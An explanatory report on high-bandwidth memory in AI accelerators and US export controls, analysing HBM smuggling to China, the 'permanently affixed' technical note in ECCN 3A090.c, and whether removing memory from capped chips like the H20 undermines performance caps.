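# Permanently affixed high-bandwidth memory as a limit on the reuse of exported AI chips

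## How AI chips and their memory are built, and why the memory is scarce

An AI accelerator is a packaged chip that does the arithmetic for AI models. In the package, one or more processor dies (a die is a single piece of silicon circuitry) sit beside several stacks of high-bandwidth memory, or HBM, which hold the model's data and feed it to the processor. US export rules restrict HBM shipped to China on its own, but for most packages that contain both parts, the restrictions depend on how powerful the processor is. HBM that may not be shipped to China alone can therefore go there in a package with a weak enough processor.

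Smugglers are moving HBM from South Korea to China, according to The Information's *How Smugglers Get Expensive Memory Chips to China from South Korea* (November 2026). TechRadar's *Smugglers are reportedly soldering top-tier HBM onto deliberately useless processors* says they pair HBM from the South Korean makers Samsung and SK Hynix with deliberately useless processors so that the package passes as a low-end chip. Workshops in Shenzhen then heat the packages and pry the memory off. A broker in Shenzhen put the current price at about $4,000, according to Stan's *HBM smuggling* (2026), and Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, has told some clients to find their own HBM.

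Removing the memory for reuse matters for more than customs enforcement. Governments that limit exported AI chips usually cap the chip's performance, and such a cap is based on the package staying whole. It doesn't account for a buyer who removes the memory in working order and mounts it beside a stronger processor. The cap's effectiveness therefore depends partly on how hard the memory is to remove. The US rule of December 2024 that first restricted HBM uses the term "permanently affixed" for memory that stays on a logic chip.

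### From wafer to package

The processor die does the computing. A die cannot be much larger than 850 square millimeters, so designers of the largest accelerators put several in one package. Nvidia's Blackwell combines two processor dies with eight stacks of HBM, according to the research group Epoch AI.

Each stack consists of eight or twelve dies of DRAM, the same basic kind of memory that laptops and phones use, on top of a base die, a logic die that connects them to the processor. Vertical connections called through-silicon vias, or TSVs, run through every layer except the top one and carry power and signals upward. The vias take up space. *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) puts the density of SK Hynix's HBM3 at 0.16 gigabits per square millimeter, against 0.296 for the company's ordinary DDR4 memory. In return, the vias allow a great many wires to work in parallel,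 so HBM can move a lot of data even though each wire runs at an unremarkable speed.

More than a thousand wires run between the processor and one stack of HBM3E, a recent generation of the memory. Neither a circuit board nor the base layer of a normal chip package can hold wires that close together, so the processor and the stacks sit on an interposer, an extra layer, usually of silicon, with very fine copper wiring. The stacks must also sit right next to the processor, because short wires save time and energy. Patel and colleagues write that only two of the processor's four edges are free for memory, since the other two carry the links that leave the package. Because space along the edges is so limited, memory makers stack the memory chips vertically.

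Assembly runs in this order:

1. A memory maker produces DRAM wafers, etches the vias and fills them with metal, adds tiny connecting bumps to the wafers, and grinds them thin.
2. The memory maker stacks the dies on a base die, bonds them, and fills the gaps between the layers. The result is a finished stack.
3. A chip foundry, usually a different company, makes the processor die.
4. A packaging plant places the processor and the stacks on the interposer and joins them.

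The memory and the processor are joined only near the end of manufacturing. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026) points out that this makes a separate export control on HBM possible. Joining them this late also makes the memory worth trying to recover. A stack is a complete product before it is attached to a processor, and its outer dimensions follow an industry standard, so a stack that survives removal can be used as a component again. The next generation, HBM4, brings base dies customized for particular accelerators, and a customized stack could be harder to use elsewhere.

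### Why bandwidth limits AI work

Memory bandwidth is the rate at which data moves between memory and processor. Processor speed has grown much faster than memory bandwidth, a problem that William Wulf and Sally McKee named the "memory wall" in 1994.

Such a model writes its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and for each new token the chip reads all the model's weights, the numbers that the model learned in training, out of memory again. Suppose a model has 100 billion weights and the chip stores each in one byte, which makes 100 gigabytes (GB). Huawei's Ascend 950 is a convenient test case because it comes in two versions that, as Epoch AI describes them, share one compute die and differ in their memory. The 950PR has a bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes per second and the 950DT has 4. The time to read the weights once is their size divided by the bandwidth:

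- 950PR: 100 GB ÷ 1,600 GB per second = 62.5 milliseconds
- 950DT: 100 GB ÷ 4,000 GB per second = 25 milliseconds

For a single user, then, the first chip can write at most 16 tokens a second and the second at most 40. Arithmetic has almost no effect on these limits. Each weight needs about two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition, so one token takes some 200 billion operations. At its peak rate for one-byte numbers, a million billion operations a second, the 950DT does this work in 0.2 milliseconds and spends more than 99% of its time waiting for data from memory.

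Engineers call this token-by-token stage decode. It follows prefill, in which the chip processes the user's prompt. The chip can process all the prompt's tokens together, so it needs to read the weights only once. For a 2,000-token prompt, the arithmetic takes about 400 milliseconds on either version of the chip, while reading the weights takes 62.5 or 25 milliseconds, depending on the version. Slow memory therefore has little effect on prefill, though it limits the speed of decode.

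Companies that run models reduce the problem by serving many users at once, so that each reading of the weights produces a token for every user. On the same idealized figures, the 950DT would need about 125 simultaneous users to keep its processor busy, and the 950PR more than 300. Serving more users helps only up to a point, because for every token the chip must also read a record of that user's conversation, called the KV cache. Users cannot share these caches, which grow as conversations get longer. Patel and colleagues conclude that bandwidth, rather than computing speed, limits most of the work of running language models.

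Epoch AI infers from photographs and production dates that the 950PR, which Huawei sells for prefill, uses cheaper, slower memory instead of HBM, and that Huawei saves its scarce HBM for the 950DT. A cap that counted only arithmetic would treat the two chips the same, although the 950DT decodes two and a half times as fast. HBM also helps Huawei compete with Nvidia. At Epoch AI's assumed prices of about $20,000 for the 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300, the B300 offers 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar, but the two offer the same bandwidth per dollar.

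### Who makes HBM

Three companies make nearly all high-bandwidth memory (HBM): SK Hynix, Samsung and the American firm Micron. AI Frontiers put their combined share of HBM wafer production at 97% in February 2026. By revenue, SK Hynix held 50% of the market in the second quarter, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint Research figures cited in *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026). These shares add up to 101% because of rounding. HBM now makes up about half the production cost of an AI chip.

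New companies struggle to start making high-bandwidth memory because small errors in stacking compound. If each bonding step succeeds 99% of the time, an example Patel and colleagues use, about 92% of the stacks are still good after eight steps and about 89% after twelve. Real losses are higher because slight unevenness in one layer adds to unevenness in the next. Patel and colleagues think even more of the trouble arises earlier, when the makers produce the dies.

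China's best hope for making HBM is ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), the world's fourth-largest DRAM maker, with 10% of global revenue. CXMT is far behind in HBM, and reports from the second half of 2026 seem to disagree about how far. In August, The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT had begun to produce HBM3E in small quantities. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* called this "risk production", the industry's term for early runs on an unproven process, and gave 2027 as a possible date for mass production. But at the end of October, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that CXMT was still planning to start, with limited production expected within two months. On November 25, Downing (2026), in *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*, wrote that no Chinese maker had HBM in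 volume. The newest report, EconoTimes' *CXMT Starts Limited HBM3E Production* (2026), dated December 7, says CXMT is making limited amounts.

Distinguishing production from volume production resolves most of the disagreement among these reports. None of them describes CXMT as producing in volume. It is unclear whether the limited production due by the end of the year has begun, or whether the latest report is describing the autumn's trial runs and samples. EconoTimes repeats the yield figures that Reuters published in October, so it may not be much of an independent check.

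Only 20% to 30% of CXMT's HBM3E meets its specifications, against around 70% at SK Hynix, so CXMT must start roughly 2.3 to 3.5 times as many chips as SK Hynix for each good one. One of Reuters' sources said that in tests the product performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3, and it will probably cost more than foreign equivalents. Companies do not normally start selling a product with these drawbacks. *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* (Hess, 2026) attributes the decision to China's memory shortage, at a time when restrictions on imported equipment are holding back new capacity.

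Forecasts of Chinese HBM production are uncertain. In August 2025 Patel and colleagues put the start of mass production of CXMT's HBM2, a much older generation, in the first half of that year, and expected the company's capacity for making TSVs to match Micron's by December. Fifteen months later Downing could find no Chinese HBM in volume. AI Frontiers guessed in February 2026 that Chinese makers would produce enough HBM that year for about 600,000 accelerators. It started from a figure of 7 million "dies", but the calculation gives 600,000 only if each of those is a whole stack, so the true number could be much lower. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is enough Chinese HBM for 240,000 units of a 96 GB version of the 950DT, counting production by both CXMT and XMC, a Wuhan firm that makes HBM for Huawei.

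Huawei has got by mainly on foreign memory. Chinese companies had months of warning before the December 2024 rule and used them. AI Frontiers reports that Huawei and Baidu laid in 6 million Samsung stacks, and that Chinese buyers took another 7 million in the last month before the restrictions came into force. At eight stacks each, that is enough for about 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerators. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Its median estimate of Huawei's output for the year is 1.5 million accelerators:

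| Accelerator | Units in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, not HBM |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Old stockpile, and HBM smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

These numbers are modeled, and Epoch AI calls the exact mix uncertain. Still, half of the accelerators have no HBM, which is hard to explain except by shortage. Prices also suggest a shortage. Chinese firms buying through unofficial channels can pay several times the normal price for HBM, according to Reuters' sources. In September, Huawei and three other Chinese designers raised the prices of their AI chips by 20% to 50% as memory costs rose.

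Epoch AI estimates that with Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output of computing power could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. If Huawei also smuggled in ten times its whole domestic HBM supply in 2028, the figure would be about 11%, an enormous gain that would still leave the company far behind Nvidia.

Finished accelerators are the other way for HBM to reach China. Nvidia's H200, which the US government now licenses for sale there, has more memory bandwidth than Chinese alternatives. It has not yet relieved the shortage. In November 2026, an estimated 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Chinese government approval, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2026). According to the same report, Beijing is pressing Washington to relax the controls on HBM itself.

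### US chip controls since 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, took nearly all of these steps. The dates and terms come from the Congressional Research Service.

- October 2022: BIS restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, including Nvidia's A100 and H100, and Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower links between chips.
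- 2023: BIS caught the A800 and H800 by counting a chip's total processing performance, a measure of its arithmetic speed, and Nvidia then announced the H20, which had less computing power but kept fast HBM3 memory.
- December 2024: BIS put controls on HBM itself, for the whole of China.
- January 2025: BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, which the incoming Trump administration never applied.
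- April 2025: BIS began to require a license for the H20 and turned down Nvidia's first application.
- August 2025: BIS reversed itself and approved the H20 and a comparable chip from AMD, on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds.
- January 2026: BIS dropped its presumption of denial for the H200 and equivalent chips and began to review license applications case by case.
- November 2026: BIS formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule and introduced controls on data centers that offer remote access to US chips, along with license requirements for five countries where it sees a high risk of diversion.

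## What a performance cap limits, and what it leaves open when memory can be removed

A performance cap is an upper limit that a regulator sets on a quantity that can be calculated from an exported chip's specifications, such as its arithmetic speed or memory bandwidth. The chip's designer can still improve everything else. For example, Nvidia slowed the links between chips from 600 gigabytes per second to 400 in the A800 and H800, according to the Congressional Research Service, and continued selling to China.

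### How the US measures arithmetic

In 2023 BIS stopped using link speed as a test. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the main measure is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, and neural network computation consists mostly of this step. The formula includes the 2 because chip makers count the multiplication and the addition separately in their data sheets, so 2 × MacTOPS is normally the advertised speed. Bit length is the length of the numbers being multiplied. Chips handle short numbers faster than long ones, often twice as fast at half the length, and multiplying by bit length roughly cancels this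 out. If different lengths give different results, the highest one counts. For a package with several processor dies, the exporter adds up their scores.

The rule also limits performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the processor dies in square millimeters. Without a density limit, a company could sell small chips that each stay under the TPP limit, and a buyer could combine many of them to match one large chip.

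Nvidia's specifications give the H20 a peak of 296 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, and the H200 a peak of 1,979 trillion. (Nvidia also advertises a figure twice as high for the H200, for calculations in which the chip skips zeros, but TPP ignores that shortcut.) The results are:

- H20: 296 × 8 = 2,368
- H200: 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

Both chips have a processor die of about 814 square millimeters, so their densities are about 2.9 and 19.4. A data-center chip falls under the 2023 controls if it meets any one of these conditions:

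- a TPP of at least 4,800
- a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2

The H20 avoids all three thresholds, but it falls only 32 points of TPP short of the middle one. That narrow margin was deliberate. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023), in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions*, described Nvidia as designing the chip right up to the limits on performance and density.

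Neither measure includes memory, so Nvidia had no reason to cut it. The H20 carries 96 GB of HBM3 in six stacks. To make it from the H100, Nvidia cut arithmetic performance by 85% but raised memory bandwidth by about a fifth, from 3.35 to 4 terabytes per second. Patel, Nishball and Xie found the H20 more than 20% faster than the H100 at running language models, which is roughly what one would expect if bandwidth limits speed.

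The table compares the two chips with some others. The figures for Huawei's Ascend 950DT and Nvidia's B300 come from Epoch AI, and those for the MI325X come from AMD, which makes it.

| Chip | Peak operations per second | TPP | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 296 trillion (8-bit) | 2,368 | 4,000 GB/s |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 1,000 trillion (8-bit) | 8,000 | 4,000 GB/s |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 trillion (8-bit) | 15,832 | 4,800 GB/s |
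| AMD MI325X | 2,615 trillion (8-bit) | 20,920 | 6,000 GB/s |
| Nvidia B300 | 13,500 trillion (4-bit) | 54,000 | 8,000 GB/s |

The H20 has the same memory bandwidth as the Ascend 950DT but less than a third of its arithmetic performance. A capped chip that pairs a weak processor with strong memory could therefore be worth taking apart for the memory.

### The thresholds of January 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set its 2026 limits to fit the H200, whereas Nvidia had cut down the H20 to fit an existing limit. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on January 15. Exporters still need a license to send these chips to China, but officials now decide case by case if a chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a "total DRAM bandwidth" below 6,500 GB/s. They still presume denial for chips that reach either limit. The H200 is comfortably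 below both limits, while the MI325X is only just below the TPP limit. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, argued in the BIS announcement that controlled sales of the H200 would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem."

Total DRAM bandwidth covers all the memory that feeds the processor, including HBM inside the package and the graphics memory (GDDR) that card makers solder onto the circuit board around it. So at this level, a designer can no longer do what Nvidia did with the H20 and give up arithmetic performance for as much memory bandwidth as it likes.

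Exporters must also meet several conditions. The chip must already be on sale in the United States, and Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that this rules out designs made only for export. Total shipments to China may not exceed half of what the company has shipped to US customers. The exporter must show that the sales will not delay American orders and describe how the Chinese buyer will screen its users and guard its site.

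Before every shipment, an independent American laboratory must also test a sample of the chips to confirm their TPP, DRAM bandwidth, external link speed and the capacity of the memory inside the package. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so chips bound for China have to pass through the United States for testing, and the US government collects a 25% tariff when they arrive there.

None of the conditions deals with taking a chip apart. The closest is the description of physical security at the buyer's site, but that security will not help if the buyer is the one who wants the memory.

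### What happened to the H200

By May 2026, BIS had reportedly approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. But in July, Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026).

By then the main obstacle was Beijing, which wants to protect demand for Chinese chips. ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s over the summer, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), although Washington had cleared each to buy up to 100,000. Chinese regulators told companies they could ship the rest to Hong Kong, which is a separate customs territory.

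That is how some 600,000 came to be waiting there by early November. If Kessler's account is right, nearly all of them arrived in under four months. On the mainland, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), several large internet companies had about 10,000 each by then, and small quantities had entered by indirect routes. So Chinese companies have H200s on the mainland, probably tens of thousands, which is a small fraction of what the US would allow. Buyers clearly want more, since a server with eight H200s cost over 6 million yuan there at the end of October, about three times the price a year earlier.

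Even large deliveries might do little to reduce demand for loose HBM. In July, according to AsiaOne, Chinese officials were prepared to let companies buy limited numbers of H200s for training models, but wanted them to favor Chinese processors for running models. The Chinese processors, which are short of HBM, would then do the work that most needs bandwidth.

### The argument from separable parts

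The argument that removable memory undermines a cap goes like this:

1. A cap describes the assembled package.
2. The parts may be worth more in another package.
3. A buyer can take the parts out in working order and use them again.
4. So a cap holds only as far as the parts stay together.

Short versions of the argument tend to leave out the third step, that the memory still works after it is removed. The argument fails without this step, because nobody can reuse memory that breaks when it comes off.

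#### Does a cap describe only the assembled package?

Total processing performance (TPP) is defined for a particular processor, and total DRAM bandwidth for a particular processor wired to particular memory. The laboratory measures both before the chips leave the United States, and no one measures them again.

Under the 2023 US rule, a computer or circuit board also needs a license if it contains a chip with a TPP over the limit. US rules are much weaker at controlling the components inside a product, because the HBM controls exclude memory packaged with a processor. Tom's Hardware's *AI chip smugglers exploit trade control loophole* describes a smuggler who owns a chip design firm and has it produce cheap, slow processors to exploit this exclusion.

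BIS has considered recombination before. It uses performance density as a control because buyers can combine small processors. No equivalent control covers memory that a buyer might collect from many low-performance chip packages.

An export license can restrict what the buyer does with a chip after it leaves the country, and a buyer who removed the memory from licensed H200s and passed it on might well violate the license. That is a real deterrent for a company like Tencent, which has a lot to lose. But the Congressional Research Service notes that BIS has had trouble inspecting licensed users in China, and a package that needs no license has no license conditions.

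#### Are the parts worth more elsewhere?

Sometimes. It depends on how good the processor is that the buyer would be throwing away.

The H200s in Hong Kong each have six stacks of HBM3E, so the stockpile contains about 3.6 million stacks, an enormous quantity by Chinese standards. But as long as the H200s work and their owners are allowed to use them, it makes no sense to move the stacks to Ascend 950DTs, because that would destroy processors with a TPP of 15,832 to supply processors with a TPP of 8,000.

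The smugglers' useless processor, or decoy, is at the opposite extreme. The buyer loses nothing by discarding it, and almost any use of the memory is an improvement. The H20 is between these extremes.

If a government lowers the TPP limit but leaves memory alone, the exported processors get worse while the memory stays as good as before, so buyers have more reason to separate them. A strict limit on arithmetic with a generous one on memory is therefore the worst combination for discouraging memory removal. The January 2026 policy is fairly safe in this respect, because it allows exports of processors that are better than anything Huawei makes.

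The value of memory removed from exported chips also depends on what China can make itself. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026, and that the ratio will fall to 11 by 2028 as Chinese production grows. Over the same period, Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from nearly 3 times to 9 times. If that is right, Huawei's main problem will gradually shift from scarce memory to weak processors, and a recovered memory stack will be worth less to it than it is today.

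#### Can a buyer reuse the parts?

Reports of workshops in Shenzhen prying memory off packages suggest that buyers can remove it at least some of the time. How often the memory survives removal matters a great deal, as the H20 example below shows.

Even if all three premises are true, removing memory from a capped chip doesn't make its processor any faster, so the cap still limits that processor. The memory can be used elsewhere, but it is useful only to someone who has a better processor and lacks memory for it. Huawei seems to be in that position now. A country with no advanced processors of its own would gain very little from the removed HBM.

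### How many H20s would it take?

Suppose a buyer wants to take memory from H20s, which have six stacks each, and put it into a stronger host chip that needs eight. The recovery rate is the share of removed stacks that still work in their new package. The buyer has to remove eight stacks at a recovery rate of 100%, 16 at 50%, and 40 at 20%.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on what the buyer destroys and what the buyer gets in return. A host chip with a TPP of 8,000, the same as Huawei's Ascend 950, would have a memory bandwidth of about 5.3 terabytes per second if it used eight of the H20's stacks.

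| Recovery rate | Stacks removed | H20s used up | TPP destroyed | Bandwidth destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8 | 1.3 | 3,160 | 5.3 TB/s |
| 50% | 16 | 2.7 | 6,310 | 10.7 TB/s |
| 20% | 40 | 6.7 | 15,790 | 26.7 TB/s |

With perfect recovery, the buyer has two and a half times as much arithmetic as before and the same bandwidth. At 50% recovery, arithmetic rises by about a quarter and bandwidth falls by half. At 20%, the buyer loses half the arithmetic and four-fifths of the bandwidth, and would have done much better to use the H20s as they were. Arithmetic breaks even at a recovery rate of about 39%.

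Moving a memory stack to another package can't make it faster than it was designed to be, so the transfer breaks even on bandwidth only if every stack survives. For decode, which depends on bandwidth, a working H20 is therefore generally better left whole. A buyer would strip one only if they badly wanted more arithmetic throughput, perhaps for training or for processing long prompts.

I think this is the most important qualification to the argument from separable parts. It is surprising because the H20 at first looks like the ideal source of memory.

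The result depends on the chip that receives the memory. If its processor matched the H200's, with a TPP of 15,832, the buyer would gain processing power at any recovery rate above about 20%. The result also changes if the H20's processor has already failed but its memory still works. The owner then loses no processing power by removing the memory, and large data centers produce a steady supply of failed chips.

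The stack counts optimistically assume that the workshop can find the bad stacks before it mounts them. If it can't, one bad stack may spoil a package that contains seven good ones and an expensive processor. Even if each recovered stack has a 95% chance of working once mounted, only about 66% of packages with eight stacks will have no faulty memory.

The host must also accept the same generation and layout of memory. A processor built for HBM3 has circuits that match HBM3's timing and voltages, and its interposer has contacts positioned to meet the stack's. The stack's height and capacity must suit the design too. Huawei's stockpile from Samsung, for example, is largely HBM2E, and Epoch AI writes that this memory does not fit the Ascend 950DT, so Huawei puts it into the older 910C.

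A designer who knows what memory will be available can plan a processor around it. Recovered memory is therefore most useful to a company that designs its own chips and expects a steady supply of one type. A buyer with a mix of stacks from different products would struggle to use them.

### Moving the processor instead of the memory

Besides moving memory to a better processor, a buyer can move a processor to a new circuit board with more memory. Hardware news sites have reported that Chinese workshops do this with Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming graphics card that comes with 32 GB of GDDR memory, moving its processor to boards better suited to AI servers.

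Adding memory to a gaming card is easier than recovering HBM, because the card's memory consists of separate chips on the board around the processor package, and repair shops routinely replace such parts. Extra chips let the card hold a larger model, but the processor has a fixed number of memory connections, so bandwidth rises little or not at all. A cap on bandwidth would therefore do little to limit this change. The January 2026 rule requires exporters to report how much memory is inside the package, but it sets no limit on capacity, and the reported figure excludes memory on the board.

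Permanently affixed HBM would not prevent this, since a gaming card has no HBM to affix. The same is true of the RTX Pro 5500, a workstation card with 84 GB of GDDR memory. Nvidia released it in September 2026, and it may fall in a gray area of the export rules, according to the Congressional Research Service. AsiaOne reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of the cards, at a combined list price of over $35 billion.

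## What US export law means by permanently affixed memory

The words "permanently affixed" come from a technical note to the US control on HBM. BIS wanted the wording to stop exporters from attaching a simple controller chip to a stack of memory and calling the result a processor. The rule does not require anyone to make memory impossible to remove.

The note is part of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), which appeared on December 5. Exporters did not have to comply with its HBM provisions until December 31. The rule added paragraph 3A090.c to the US control list entry that already covered advanced processors. That entry's code, 3A090, is an export control classification number (ECCN), which exporters use to look up a product's license requirements.

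BIS reasoned that Chinese AI chips relied on imported HBM, so restricting the memory would slow China's efforts to make its own accelerators. An exporter now needs a license to send HBM covered by the paragraph to China, Macau or any other country under a US arms embargo. Officials presume denial if the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places, and presume approval for other companies that operate there. The control also covers foreign-made memory if the maker used US technology or tools, which is how it applies to Samsung and SK Hynix.

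Besides shipments into China, the requirement covers two kinds of transaction that matter for smuggling: transfers of HBM inside China, and deliveries to other countries if the exporter knows that the memory is for a company headquartered in China.

BIS has revised its chip controls several times since December 2024, but none of these changes appears to alter that month's wording on HBM. A rule of January 16, 2025 (Federal Register, 2025) changed the paragraph on the most powerful processors and gave the public until March 14 to comment on the December rule. In January 2026, BIS changed how officials review license applications for chips like the H200 but left the control list alone. The November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026), does amend the list, but its new control on data centers leaves out 3A090.c, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison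 Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That makes sense because the control is based on TPP, which memory does not have.

### How the control measures memory

Paragraph 3A090.c applies to HBM with a memory bandwidth density greater than 2 GB/s per square millimeter. The density is the memory's bandwidth divided by the area of the stack or package.

A stack of HBM2E or HBM3E has 1,024 data wires. HBM2E commonly runs each wire at 3.2 gigabits per second and measures roughly 10 by 11 millimeters. HBM3E runs at around 9.2 gigabits per second and measures about 11 by 11. There are eight bits in a byte, so:

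- HBM2E: 1,024 × 3.2 ÷ 8 = 410 GB/s, and 410 ÷ 110 = 3.7 GB/s per square millimeter
- HBM3E: 1,024 × 9.2 ÷ 8 = 1,178 GB/s, and 1,178 ÷ 121 = 9.7 GB/s per square millimeter

Both are well over the limit. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that every HBM stack then in production exceeded it. Other kinds of memory fall far below it. A GDDR7 chip on an RTX 5090 gaming card supplies 112 GB/s and has a package area of about 168 square millimeters, which gives a density of 0.7. The control applies to any DRAM over the limit, whether or not it follows the industry's HBM standard, so a maker cannot avoid the control by selling a non-standard variant under another name.

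BIS chose density because a limit on bandwidth alone would have been easy to avoid. Memory makers could have sold smaller stacks, each below the limit, and accelerator designers could have used more of them at little extra cost.

The definition itself has a weakness, though. When a stack is inside a package, the exporter must use the area of the package, so a larger package gives a lower density. One HBM3E stack in a package 25 millimeters square has a density of 1,178 ÷ 625, or 1.9. Read literally, the control no longer applies to it, even though the memory is the same. BIS presumably had in mind an ordinary memory package, barely larger than its contents, and it could reply that a lone stack in an oversized package is still plainly HBM sold on its own. That reply would be sensible, but little in the definition supports it.

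### License Exception HBM

A license exception lets exporters ship a controlled product without applying for a license if they meet certain conditions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* lists the conditions for memory, and the most restrictive is a density limit of 3.3 GB/s per square millimeter. HBM2E exceeds the limit at 3.7. The previous generation, HBM2, supplied 256 GB/s from about 92 square millimeters when it came out in 2016, which puts it under the limit at 2.8. An official notice to exporters, *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C71*, refers to "certain less advanced HBM units", which in practice means memory about ten years old.

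BIS created the exception so that American and allied companies could keep using packaging plants in China. The exporter must have its headquarters in the United States or a listed allied country and must not have a Chinese parent company. The buyer must be the company that designed the finished chip, because BIS considered distributors a greater diversion risk. The memory must go directly to the packaging plant, which cannot be part of a site in China that also makes advanced chips.

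If the plant's owner is American or from an allied country, the plant confirms in writing that it packaged the memory and sent the finished chips to their designer. Any other plant must return the finished chips to the exporter. The exporter must then count the stacks inside them and compare the total with the number sent out before forwarding the chips to the buyer. In either case, the finished chips must normally stay below the thresholds for controlled processors.

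If the count of memory stacks is off by more than 1%, the exporter has to hold back the finished chips and stop supplying memory to that designer or plant until it can explain the difference. If it can't, it must report to BIS within 60 days of discovering the difference. BIS expected the exception to produce about ten notifications a year.

These careful precautions guard against losing memory on the way to the packaging plant or inside it. They end when the finished chips reach the designer, which may be a Chinese company. BIS treated a stack as accounted for once it was in a finished package, even though a buyer could remove it.

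### The note on co-packaged chips

An accelerator's dominant function determines whether it is classified as memory or as a processor. Under BIS's technical note to 3A090.c, the HBM control does not apply "where the dominant function of the co-packaged integrated circuit is processing". In that case, the exporter classifies the whole package as a processor, using its TPP and performance density.

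The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said its concern was high-bandwidth memory (HBM) exported as a separate product. Once a manufacturer has built the memory into something else, BIS argued, the controls on that other product are "sufficient to address the export control concerns". The agency relied on the same idea in a temporary license for foreign companies that manufacture in China, set to run until December 31, 2026. The license allows HBM to end up in any country once it is inside a product that is not itself on the license's list of advanced computing items, a provision BIS wrote with consumer electronics in mind.

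Under the next sentence of the note, the HBM control does cover memory "permanently affixed to a logic integrated circuit designed as a control interface" if that circuit includes a physical layer, or PHY. A PHY is the circuitry that sends and receives electrical signals over the wires to the processor.

Every normal HBM stack already has a chip like this, its base die. Without the sentence on permanence, an exporter could have argued that any stack was a co-packaged chip, since it contains both DRAM and logic. The exporter would still have had to show that the stack's dominant function was processing, but BIS evidently preferred to settle the matter. The same sentence also addresses a stack mounted on a separate controller.

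Permanent attachment therefore keeps memory under the stricter control. A chip maker does not have to attach memory permanently for the memory in an accelerator to escape that control. An accelerator's classification depends on its dominant function, not on how hard its memory is to remove. BIS would classify two accelerators with identical processors and memory the same way, even if a technician could unclip the memory stacks from one but would destroy them by trying to remove them from the other.

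The note defines neither "permanently" nor "dominant function". The missing definition of "permanently" matters little, because memory loosely attached to a controller would stay under the HBM control anyway, since its dominant function wouldn't be processing. The missing definition of "dominant function" is a much more serious gap, because BIS set no minimum TPP for the processor and no minimum share of the package's cost or silicon area.

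### Five cases

An exporter can classify an item in four steps:

1. Calculate its memory bandwidth density. At 2 or below, 3A090.c does not apply.
2. Check whether it contains any logic beyond a control interface. If not, it is memory and 3A090.c applies.
3. If it does contain other logic, decide whether processing is the dominant function. If not, 3A090.c still applies.
4. If processing is dominant, classify the package as a processor by its TPP and performance density.

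#### A bare stack

A stack of HBM3E has a memory bandwidth density of 9.7 GB/s per square millimeter, and its only logic is the base die, which serves as an interface, so it falls under 3A090.c. An exporter would need a license to send it to a Chinese company, and officials would presume denial. The license exception would not apply because it covers only stacks with a density below 3.3.

#### A stack on a controller

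Now suppose the exporter mounts the same stack on a separate logic chip that schedules reads and writes and contains a PHY. The chip can be complicated, but it doesn't run the user's programs. This is almost exactly the arrangement BIS described in the sentence on permanence, so 3A090.c applies again. The exporter's best chance of avoiding that control would be to use a very large package and rely on the literal definition of density.

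#### An H20-type accelerator

The H20's six memory stacks have a combined bandwidth of 4,000 GB/s, or about 667 GB/s each, which gives each stack a bandwidth density of about 5.5 GB/s per square millimeter. Each stack would need a license if it were shipped alone. But customers buy the H20 to run AI models, so its dominant function is clearly processing.

The exporter therefore checks the chip against the processor thresholds. Nvidia designed the H20 to stay below them, so the control list did not require a license for it. When BIS decided in April 2025 to require one anyway, it had to instruct Nvidia separately. The H200 is also outside the HBM paragraph for the same reason, but the processor controls cover it.

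#### A decoy processor with top-grade memory

Suppose a smuggler packages eight stacks of HBM3E with a processor that performs 1 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 8. If processing is the package's dominant function, the control list requires no license, because the package is far below the thresholds. If processing is not the dominant function, and the package is small enough to have a memory bandwidth density above 2, the exporter needs a license that BIS would almost certainly refuse.

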